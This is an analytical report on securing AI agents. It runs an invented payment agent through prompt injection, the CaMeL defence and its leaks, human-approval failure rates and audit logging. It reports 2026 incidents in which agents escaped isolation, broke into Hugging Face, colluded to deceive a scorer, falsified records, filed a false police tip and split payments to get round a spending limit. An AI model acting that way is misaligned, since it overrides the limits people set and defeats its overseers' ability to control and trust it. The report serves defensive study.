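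Even the 1% bound is less reliable against an attacker who adapts, because it assumes that future attacks come from the same pool as the tested ones. A criminal can rent the same model, build an imitation of the payment agent, and discard every attack that fails, so the first invoice the company receives may be the thousandth version. CAISI's results show how much this can change the rate. The 11% measured for the old attack was accurate, but it was no use for predicting the rate for the new one.

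An update to the model or to the agent's instructions can also change the rate suddenly. As Nasr and colleagues note, tests cannot prove that a defence is robust. At best, they can show that a serious effort failed to break it. The company can truthfully report that none of its 300 attacks worked, but it can't claim on that basis that the agent is 99% secure.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

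A design that blocks an attack through its structure partly avoids this problem, since an assessor can examine the structure as well as count failed attacks. The best-known example is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter.

Suppose the clerk asks the payment agent to pay invoice 1187 from Northfield Paper. The planning model receives only this request and a description of the tools, never the invoice itself. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, compares them with the contract, and prepares a payment if they match.

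The interpreter then runs the program line by line. When it needs the amount, it gives the invoice to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the company's policies. For example, a policy could forbid payments to an account number taken from an email, so the number has to come from the supplier file.

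Suppose the invoice contains the hidden sentence saying that this supplier needs no contract check. The sentence reaches only the reading model, which can't remove the check because it is already part of the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. Like the protection from a parameterised query, this guarantee holds however the attacker words the sentence.

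The guarantee does not cover the values themselves. A misled reading model could return the wrong amount or falsely report that the paper had arrived. The policies can catch a wrong account number but not these false answers.

The protection also depends on the first request being trustworthy. If the clerk pastes part of a supplier's email into it, the planning model may treat an attacker's text as an instruction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps: trust in the first request, manipulated output, and side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak.

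Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks of this indirect kind in the way CaMeL tracks information. In one, a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips, because CaMeL updates its labels only for steps that run. In the other, the software tries again after a policy has blocked a run. Each blocked or permitted run can reveal one yes-or-no fact, so many retries could reveal a whole secret. Both flaws can be repaired, but they show that an assessor has to check a design's implementation as well as the design.

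### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL stops attacks very well in tests. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces another defence of the same name, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. But that version completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of their five models. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

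All three results come from designers of competing systems, and an adapted version may work less well than the original. But the three groups worked separately and all found a major drawback, so the finding is probably sound for the models they used.

This design can fail on legitimate tasks because the planning model has to write the whole program before the invoice is opened. If the contract turns out to be in two files, or the invoice refers to an earlier email, the program may have no branch for it. An ordinary agent would change its plan after reading the invoice, which is useful to the company but also makes the agent easy to hijack.

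Better models may reduce this loss, since they can foresee more cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their own version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones. One co-author helped design the original CaMeL, so this more favourable result also comes from an interested party.

A less strict design can be a reasonable compromise. Progent limits the tools an agent may use for each request, and ROPE checks where sensitive details came from. In the main tests by Ma and colleagues, each reduced the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. Adaptive attacks against them succeeded no more than 11% of the time, even for vaguely worded tasks. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but it is far too high for one that prepares payments.

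### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that several agents, each protected by CaMeL, can still fail as a group. When one agent includes text from a database in its request to another, the second agent treats the whole request as a trusted order. An attacker who plants a sentence in the database can then choose the second agent's actions. The invented company could have the same weakness if it protected its reader and actuator separately and let them exchange free text.

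The remedy, called multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for trusted instructions and data. In tests across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without any protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that ordinary attacks rarely exploit the gap left by CaMeL on each agent, although an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. In one smaller experiment, CaMeL stopped all five attempts at a different attack on a group of agents. With only five trials, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 45%, so the argument that CaMeL protects against it depends almost entirely on CaMeL's design.

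*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents normally look at the screen before each step, but CaMeL's planning model must not see it. The planning model instead writes a long program with branches for many possible screens, such as one with a cookie notice. The resulting system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake button to steer the agent into a harmful branch already in the program. Policies help less here, because a click in the same place might close a notice or open a malicious site.

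Garby and colleagues rebuilt the idea on a mathematical foundation, with computer-checked security proofs. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. CaMeL's policies cover single uses of a tool, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that cover a whole run. In the invented company, such a rule could require that every payment order eventually leads to a report to the accounts staff.

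These systems are still research prototypes, and the tests use simulated tasks. For routine work, a company can apply the basic idea today more cheaply. Its programmers can write the invoice procedure once as ordinary code and use a language model only to extract the amount and invoice number.

### Which official recommendations can an assessor test?

A usable test for prompt injection needs a procedure, a description of the attacker, and a threshold for passing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners supply part of the procedure by recommending that organisations try agents in a sandbox, have specialists attack them regularly, and sample several responses to the same prompt. They want organisations to base their scenarios on "relevant threat models", but they leave each organisation to decide what the attacker knows and how long the attacker may try, and they set no maximum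 success rate for attacks.

An assessor can therefore confirm that a company ran a test, but not that its agent passed. One company could spend an hour trying published attacks and another could hire specialists for a month, and both would have followed the advice. The agencies have a good reason to be cautious about setting a fixed threshold, because they think current tests can give different results after small changes in wording. A threshold could also encourage companies to choose easy attacks.

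None of the principles in the UK's code of practice for AI security mentions prompt injection. The British agency's essay on SQL injection describes a clear attacker for designers to plan for, who has direct access to the agent's tools, but it sets no test. NIST has published CAISI's improvements to AgentDojo, so anyone can repeat much of the hijacking test, but this is research and NIST has not made it a requirement. In a public request in January 2026, CAISI also asked how companies measure the security of their agents, MeriTalk reported.

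The advice on isolation is much easier to check, though it has less to do with prompt injection. If an agent should have no write access to logs, an assessor can try to change a log from the agent's account, and the control fails if any attempt succeeds. The attacker's wording doesn't matter, because ordinary software enforces the rule. Halving the damage from each successful attack lowers the expected loss as much as halving the success rate does, and an assessor can confirm the reduction in damage with far more certainty.

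NIST could write a requirement for the model itself, such as the following example with invented numbers. Before deployment and after every model update, two specialists who know all the defences spend 40 hours attacking a copy of the agent. They try to make it take each harmful action that the company has listed, repeat promising attacks 25 times, and report the success rate for each action. If any attack moves money to an unapproved account, the company has to disconnect the payment tool until it has fixed the cause. Two companies that passed would have faced comparable attackers, though passing would not prove that either company's agent is safe.

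## Can human approval and logging keep an agent accountable?

Human approval and logging can only partly keep an agent accountable. People who approve an agent's actions miss many of the bad ones, and they seem to miss more as they review more requests. A good log can show which agent paid whom, but not who is responsible for the payment.

### What the joint guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a human to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want a person to review every request to delete logs. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the invented company's payment agent made that decision, a sentence in an invoice might cause it to treat a large payment as routine.

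Other recommendations are for operators to monitor an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and to have unusual patterns trigger an alert or a pause. Operators should keep unified logs of what agents send each other, in a place agents can't write to. They should be able to restore a system to an earlier version that behaved well, and should test their plans for containing a compromised agent.

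An assessor can easily check that a payment above the limit waits for human approval, but it is harder to check that the approver reads the request. The agencies recommend testing whether an agent can get around human approval, though they don't specify how many bad requests an approver should catch.

### How often do people catch a bad request?

In their NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo compare approval fatigue with "MFA bombing". In that attack, someone who has stolen a password sends repeated login requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that constantly asks for permission gets its user into the same habit of approving without thinking, even with no attacker involved. An approval given without thought is poor evidence that the person authorized the action, so the company loses much of the accountability it wanted from asking.

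Delegating work to an agent may make this worse because, according to *Are You Sure?* (2026), people who delegate shift from asking whether something is safe to asking whether it is done.

Anthropic has published the largest set of figures, from its coding agent Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

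Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. But even if the true rate were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would still get through.

Three smaller studies found higher rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions in simulated office tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent that sometimes went beyond its task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people check an agent's code, some of which contained defects that the automatic checks missed.

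| Study | People in this condition | How common the bad cases were | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 requests | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 36 | 2 of 6 tasks | 28% in the first round, 51% in the second |

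The tasks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But in each of the three smaller studies, at least a third of the cases were bad, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. False invoices are much rarer in a normal week at the invented company, so its staff's rate may be closer to 13.6% than to 59.6%.

The company can't solve this by asking approvers how sure they are. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a hidden defect.

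Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The study didn't directly measure code quality, so the agents' code may have improved. But the fall in comments suggests that at least part of the rise in approvals came from reduced scrutiny.

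Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even a careful user would have struggled to judge the command.

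### What do the remedies give up?

One remedy is to include more information in each approval request. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The researchers' design adds to the request the user's original restriction and a sentence explaining that the file was built from raw invoice rows.

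Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with a full log in time order, and 24.2% with the new design. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the new design, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, and participants refused slightly more legitimate requests. The extra time may be impractical for a company that requires approval for every action.

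A second remedy is to approve a whole plan in advance, which Fisher and Galluzzo call a "flight plan". The clerk could approve "check invoice 1187 against the contract and pay it if they match" once, and the agent would not need to ask at each step. People seem to review plans more carefully than single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests, though many who rejected a plan may just have wanted a different approach.

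When the clerk approves the plan, the amount and account number are still unknown because the agent has not yet opened the invoice. *Waypoint* (2026) cites findings that a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust, and that some users checked an agent's work less because they assumed it had followed the plan. Plan approval therefore needs software that makes the agent follow the plan, as CaMeL does, although agents using CaMeL finish fewer tasks.

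Requiring approval only above a risk threshold is the simplest way to reduce the number of requests. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging low-risk steps and checking them afterwards, while generally requiring a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. The company then has no prior review of anything below the threshold. With a $5,000 threshold, the 200 payments of $4,900 would go out before anyone saw them, unless a daily cap stopped them.

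Users can also set rules in advance. In Yan's study, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. This group stopped only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed every action. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. Yan did not establish why. Security staff might write firmer rules than these participants did, but the study does not support leaving the rules to ordinary users.

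Finally, another AI model can review the agent's actions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test, in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

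An automated reviewer gives the user less control and transparency. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that they often make users choose between constant requests and an automated reviewer whose workings they can barely see. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the software sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. A company that relied on this setting could wrongly believe that a person had approved every action. Automated review also does not fit neatly with the joint guidance, because people write the reviewer's criteria but a model decides whether each case meets them.

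For human approval to work, the agent also has to obey refusals. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

The best arrangement for the payment agent is probably to combine fixed rules with human review. The rules could approve a payment when the amount, supplier and account all match the accounting system, and a person could review only mismatches and new suppliers. The company could also occasionally add a harmless false request to the queue, as Anthropic did, and count how many its staff catch, which would give an assessor a number to check. However, these tests may not keep staff alert for long. In a small sample from the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after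 a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

### What must the record of one payment hold?

Suppose Northfield Paper complains that it never received the $3,200 for invoice 1187. An investigator needs more than the payment tool's log to find out what happened. The table shows a record with enough detail to reconstruct the payment.

| Part of the record | Entry for invoice 1187 | Software that writes it |
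|---|---|---|
| User | The clerk's identity and exact request | The program that accepts requests |
| Agent | The agent and sub-agent, with the versions of the model and instructions | The program that starts agents |
| Delegation | What each token allowed, for whom and until when | The authorization server |
| Inputs | Copies of the email, invoice and contract as the agent received them | The mailbox and contract store |
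| Approval, if required | Who approved, when, and what was on the screen | The approval tool |
| Tool call | The amount, payee and account number in the order | The payment tool |
| Outcome | Whether the tool accepted the order and the bank paid it | The payment tool and the bank's reply |

The investigator can use these entries to distinguish causes that would otherwise look the same. If the saved invoice contains a hidden instruction, the agent was probably misled. If the account number in the order differs from the one on the approval screen, something changed after the clerk approved it. If both show the same wrong account, the clerk missed the error.

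The payment agent writes none of these entries itself. Hossain and colleagues built their monitor on the same principle. It records the calls an agent actually makes, with their details and effects, and tracks which files the agent used to create others. When evidence is missing, the monitor reports "unknown" rather than treating the action as safe.

The joint guidance recommends recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, but it doesn't include a list of required fields like this one. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to tie those actions to a human's authorization. Denying the agent write access to the log is a good start, but an administrator could still alter it. The company could store a copy with an outside service that doesn't let anyone edit old entries.

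### Why is such a record hard to keep?

If the agent uses the clerk's password, no later analysis can reliably separate the first two rows of the table. Sub-agents also spread the record across more logs. The payment agent, its sub-agent and the payment service may each number their entries differently, so the company needs one task number that every program copies into its entries.

Logs also grow quickly. The model receives the whole text again in each round, so a simple log of ten rounds might contain the same invoice ten times. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend methods that save space without losing critical information, but nobody knows in advance which sentence will be critical. Storing each document once and referring to it by a fingerprint would remove most of the repetition without losing information. The log would still contain confidential contracts,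 so the company would have to guard it as carefully as the originals.

Even a perfect record of what the agent read and did often cannot explain why it did it, because the agent can respond differently to the same input. An investigator can usually reproduce a conventional program's fault by giving it the same input again. But if the payment agent pays the same invoice correctly in a retest, that proves little, because the original error might occur only once in 200 runs.

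### Why not ask the agent?

An agent can produce a fluent explanation of any payment, but the model generates that explanation like any other text, so it may not describe how the payment came about. The agent might report that it checked the contract and found a match, whether or not it did. If a hidden instruction misled the agent, the same instruction may also shape the explanation.

Agents also leave things out of what they tell users. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, in tasks where a fact on one page made a later step harmful. In each of three sets of results, agents that took the harmful step stayed silent about it at least 20 times as often as they disclosed it to the user. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of whether agents report their work honestly, therefore compares each report with a time-ordered record of what the agent saw and did.

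Anthropic applies the same caution to its automated reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' output made the reviewer less accurate in Anthropic's tests.

An agent's explanation can still give the investigator a lead. If the agent reports that it checked the contract, the investigator can look for the request in the contract store's log. The six agencies likewise recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

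### Stopping the agent and undoing the damage

People can miss an agent's actions even when they monitor it live. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight of them described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. A rule that pauses the payment agent after three payments to new accounts doesn't depend on a person keeping up with the screen.

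The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well. This kind of rollback repairs the agent but doesn't recover money already sent. The company could prepare payments during the day and release them at 5 p.m., giving staff time to cancel a false one before it reached the bank. Suppliers would wait a few hours longer, which seems a minor drawback.

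The company's incident plan should also cover the agent's memory. If an attacker has planted a note saying that a certain supplier needs no contract check, restoring last week's instructions won't remove the note. Staff would need to disable the agent's identity, stop its sub-agents, hold unpaid orders, save the logs, and only then restore the program and a clean copy of the notes. They should practise this beforehand, because a hurried response can go wrong, as when Cline deleted the wrong key.

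### Who acted, and who is responsible?

Suppose a complete record shows that the payment agent, acting for the clerk, sent $3,200 to the wrong account at 9:05 and that the clerk had approved the payment. The record identifies the agent and the clerk, but others also shaped the result. The accounts manager set the approval threshold, the IT department gave the agent its access, a supplier may have built the payment tool, and an AI developer trained the model.

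OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* illustrates the difficulty of assigning blame with the example of an agent that makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. The user could have refused to delegate purchases, the company that deployed the agent could have required approval, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Each can blame the others, and the blame may fall on somebody who could not reasonably have prevented the loss. The paper argues that accountability should give people an incentive to reduce harm as efficiently as possible.

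By that standard, the clerk's click is a poor basis for assigning blame. If people catch only 5% of dangerous requests late in a session, a manager who sends the clerk 60 requests a day has more influence over the outcome than the clerk. A company that could always blame the clerk for approving a request would also have less reason to improve its rules. It would be fairer to hold the manager responsible for keeping requests few and clear, and the clerk responsible for reading them.

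The joint guidance tells organisations to "define legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. It does not specify who should be accountable or own the risk. An internal policy can name the manager who answers to the board, but it can't by itself bind the bank, the AI developer or a court. The guidance leaves open whether the company can recover its loss from the supplier of a faulty agent, whether an employee who approved a misleading request is personally liable, and who pays when agents from two companies cause a loss together. The answers will depend on contracts and national law. Even with a good audit record of the facts, a court would still have to decide what each party owed the others.

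## Do these controls hold when the agent oversteps without an attacker?

Narrow permissions, isolation and spending caps still help when an agent oversteps without an attacker, because they limit what it can reach whatever the cause. Filters for malicious text and checks for altered code help much less, because there may be none to find. In incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, agents got past limits that were weak or badly defined, and people were slow to notice or act.

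Access control usually guards against outsiders, employees who abuse their position, and mistakes. Suppose the invented company tells its payment agent to clear all supplier bills by Friday, and an invoice for $7,000 arrives. The payment tool rejects orders above $5,000, so the agent splits the bill into two orders of $3,500. Nobody has hidden an instruction in the invoice or stolen a key. The agent has legitimate access, like an employee, and is doing its job, but it has got around the limit as an intruder would. A limit written to catch honest errors may not prevent that.

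### What the agencies and NIST expect

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cover this problem under behaviour risks. One such risk is "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves its stated goal through a loophole that goes against the goal's purpose. The split invoice would be an example. The agencies also warn that an agent may misread a vague request, or take extreme steps if nobody enforces clear boundaries.

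The agencies also warn about deception. Some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, and an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or restricted. Agents may also change their behaviour when something suggests they are being tested. A company could then approve an agent for good behaviour that it shows only in tests. The agencies don't say how often any of this happens.

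The agencies recommend that developers run adversarial tests to find loopholes before release. Operators should write explicit "do-not-do" rules, make agents stop and ask a human when a situation is uncertain, and look for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. They should also test regularly whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including "communication barriers". An assessor can confirm that such tests take place, but the agencies don't define what counts as passing.

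The joint guidance uses the term "insider threat" only for an agent that an attacker has compromised. In its January 2026 request for information, NIST distinguished more clearly between attacks and harmful behaviour that arises without an attacker. It listed hostile data and planted backdoors separately from uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. It also asked whether some established cybersecurity practices are wrong for agents.

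### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI ran the agents in closed environments and let them fetch software packages from an internal service.

The agents used that service to exchange messages and reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face with login keys that other people had left exposed. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 server processes in Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents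 that were supposed to be isolated from each other joined the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that they joined in despite recognising that it was outside their task. Much of the pressure on them came from tasks that may have had no solution. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Training had also taught the main model to work this way. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to change the time on a post, but the agent's interface had no function for that. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and training rewarded the result in cases like this.

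OpenAI and METR differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions. METR found that they had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they were trying to learn how the scorer worked in order to deceive it. METR's account is more worrying because it means the agents were mainly working against the oversight of the task. It is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, but the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

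Some agents also falsified records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. If so, keeping the logs out of the agents' reach was one control that worked.

### Four warnings in eight weeks

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
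|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Did not escalate it to the leaders of incident response |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents in administrator-level control of the package service | Rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential, and resumed tests on July 7 |
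| July 19 | Unusual activity on internal systems | Stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and first got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had already announced on July 16.

Comparing these events with the joint guidance takes some inference. The most obvious missing control was a separate identity for each agent, because many agents shared one credential for the package service. But OpenAI removed that credential in early July, and the agents had a new message board within days. Separate identities would therefore probably have done more to help investigators than to hinder the agents.

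The test also lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' agents, such as stricter instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. However, these experiments measured a failure that OpenAI already knew about.

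Isolation failed because it depended on a shared service with undiscovered flaws. When OpenAI blocked one route, the agents found another. Monitoring worked better, producing alerts on June 27 and July 5, but the response to them was weak. The agencies recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If such a protocol had paused the test on June 27 until somebody understood what the agents were doing, the July break-in would probably not have happened. Short-lived credentials at Hugging Face would also have helped, because many of the exposed keys would have expired before the agents found them.

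By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since removed the package service from that environment and is adding two independent layers of network isolation. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and alert staff at any hour. OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But staff had received an alert two weeks before it, so a more important change is probably the new rule that they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

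No outsider has tested OpenAI's explanation of its slow response. METR's team of three spent six days at the company, focused on July 7 to 13, and did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident.

### Anthropic's agents on real websites

The actions Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026 did far less damage, but some of the tasks behind them were closer to ordinary office work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in the agents' own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false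 tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

The best-known case began on July 18, when Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The agent submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

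It is debatable whether this agent exceeded its authority. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). So Anthropic had the "do-not-do" rules that the agencies recommend, and the agent did something harmful that wasn't on the list. In a separate case, an agent submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

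A tool that can read pages but can't send anything would probably have prevented both cases. Where a task requires a form, human approval before the agent submits it might also have worked, since a reviewer can recognise a false murder tip more easily than a slightly wrong payment. The recipient's spam filter stopped the tip, but Anthropic could not have relied on it.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and it is changing its training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic had already built, which blocks an action and alerts a human when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. That classifier would probably have missed the police tip, because the agent was supposed to have internet access and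 filling in a form is not an escape.

Anthropic was also slow to find some more serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One took place in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some of the relevant ones. Anthropic had the records all along, but logs can't help limit damage until someone reads them. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

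### Do tests at AI companies resemble ordinary work?

These incidents don't show how often the invented company's agent would overstep. In the hacking tests, developers had removed safeguards and asked models to break into systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which concerns a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That model was unusually good at hacking and had internet access and no cyber safeguards, so the rate can't be applied to an agent that pays for paper.

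The police tip is harder to dismiss, because it involved a small model on an everyday website. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Unlike the AI developers, an ordinary company can't retrain the model and is unlikely to have staff who can investigate an alert overnight.

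Impossible tasks are common in ordinary work too. An invoice may refer to a contract that doesn't exist, or a supplier's website may be down on the day a payment is due. Telling the agent that every unpaid bill is a failure encourages it to look for a workaround. The company should accept "could not complete" as a result and send those cases to a clerk. The payment tool should also add up all orders for the same invoice, so that splitting the $7,000 bill gains nothing.

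### Treat the agent as an insider?

One response is to assume that an agent may misuse its access, as a bank assumes its staff may, and to contain it. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute, calls such an agent a "synthetic insider threat". Its access is authorised, so defences against outsiders don't stop it. It can collect data and credentials in small steps that each comply with the rules, and it has no colleagues who might notice a change in its mood. The skills that make it useful in a complicated organisation could also help it avoid monitoring there.

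Conventional tools raised several of the alerts at OpenAI, so Mallah goes too far in calling this threat "entirely invisible" to conventional detection. The comparison with an insider is also imperfect, because a dishonest clerk usually wants something for himself. Anthropic has studied simulated cases in which models pursued motives of their own, such as protecting another model, but the agents in the July and October incidents were mostly trying to finish assigned work. They were more like a salesperson who breaks the rules to meet a target, in which case a manager should examine the target as well as the person.

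Agents are easier to supervise than employees in some ways. A company can pause an agent without notice, test copies of it thousands of times, and sometimes read its written reasoning. But agents can also cooperate on a larger scale than employees can. The joint guidance recommends that several agents approve moderate-risk actions. In July, hundreds of agents with separate tasks worked together against their scorer. This suggests that approval by copies of the same model is weak protection, although the incident didn't test this directly, because nobody had asked those agents to check each other.

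Containment mostly extends the existing frameworks, which already cover least privilege, isolation and logging. Mallah identifies three gaps in them. They assume that a system has a fixed attack surface and predictable outputs, they don't specify whose instructions take priority among users, developers and other agents, and they don't cover what groups of agents may do together. Mallah wants developers to rely first on fixed rules outside the model and to use AI supervisors only as a supplement. Mallah also wants monitors that can shut down an agent without waiting for a human. The July incident supports giving monitors that power, though they will also stop some legitimate work.

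Frameworks would also need to define incidents more broadly, a need Anthropic and Microsoft had already pointed out to NIST. OpenAI had the same problem in July, when its agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into traditional safety or security categories.

### Or withhold high-stakes work?

The other response is to keep agents away from high-stakes tasks until somebody can show that they behave reliably. The joint guidance partly takes this approach by restricting agents to low-risk tasks. It also gives milder advice, which is to extend an agent's autonomy in stages and withdraw it after failures.

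The main difficulty is deciding when the evidence is good enough. Suppose the invented company would accept one overstep in 10,000 invoices. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the agent would have to process about 30,000 invoices in a row without overstepping. At 50 invoices per working day, that takes more than two years, and a new version of the model would restart the count. Testing with simulated invoices is faster, but an agent may behave better if it recognises the simulation.

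An agent may also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic told Claude that its hacking tests were a simulation, and found that the model tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Test results can therefore overstate or understate how safely an agent will behave in real use, which makes it hard for any framework to set a pass mark.

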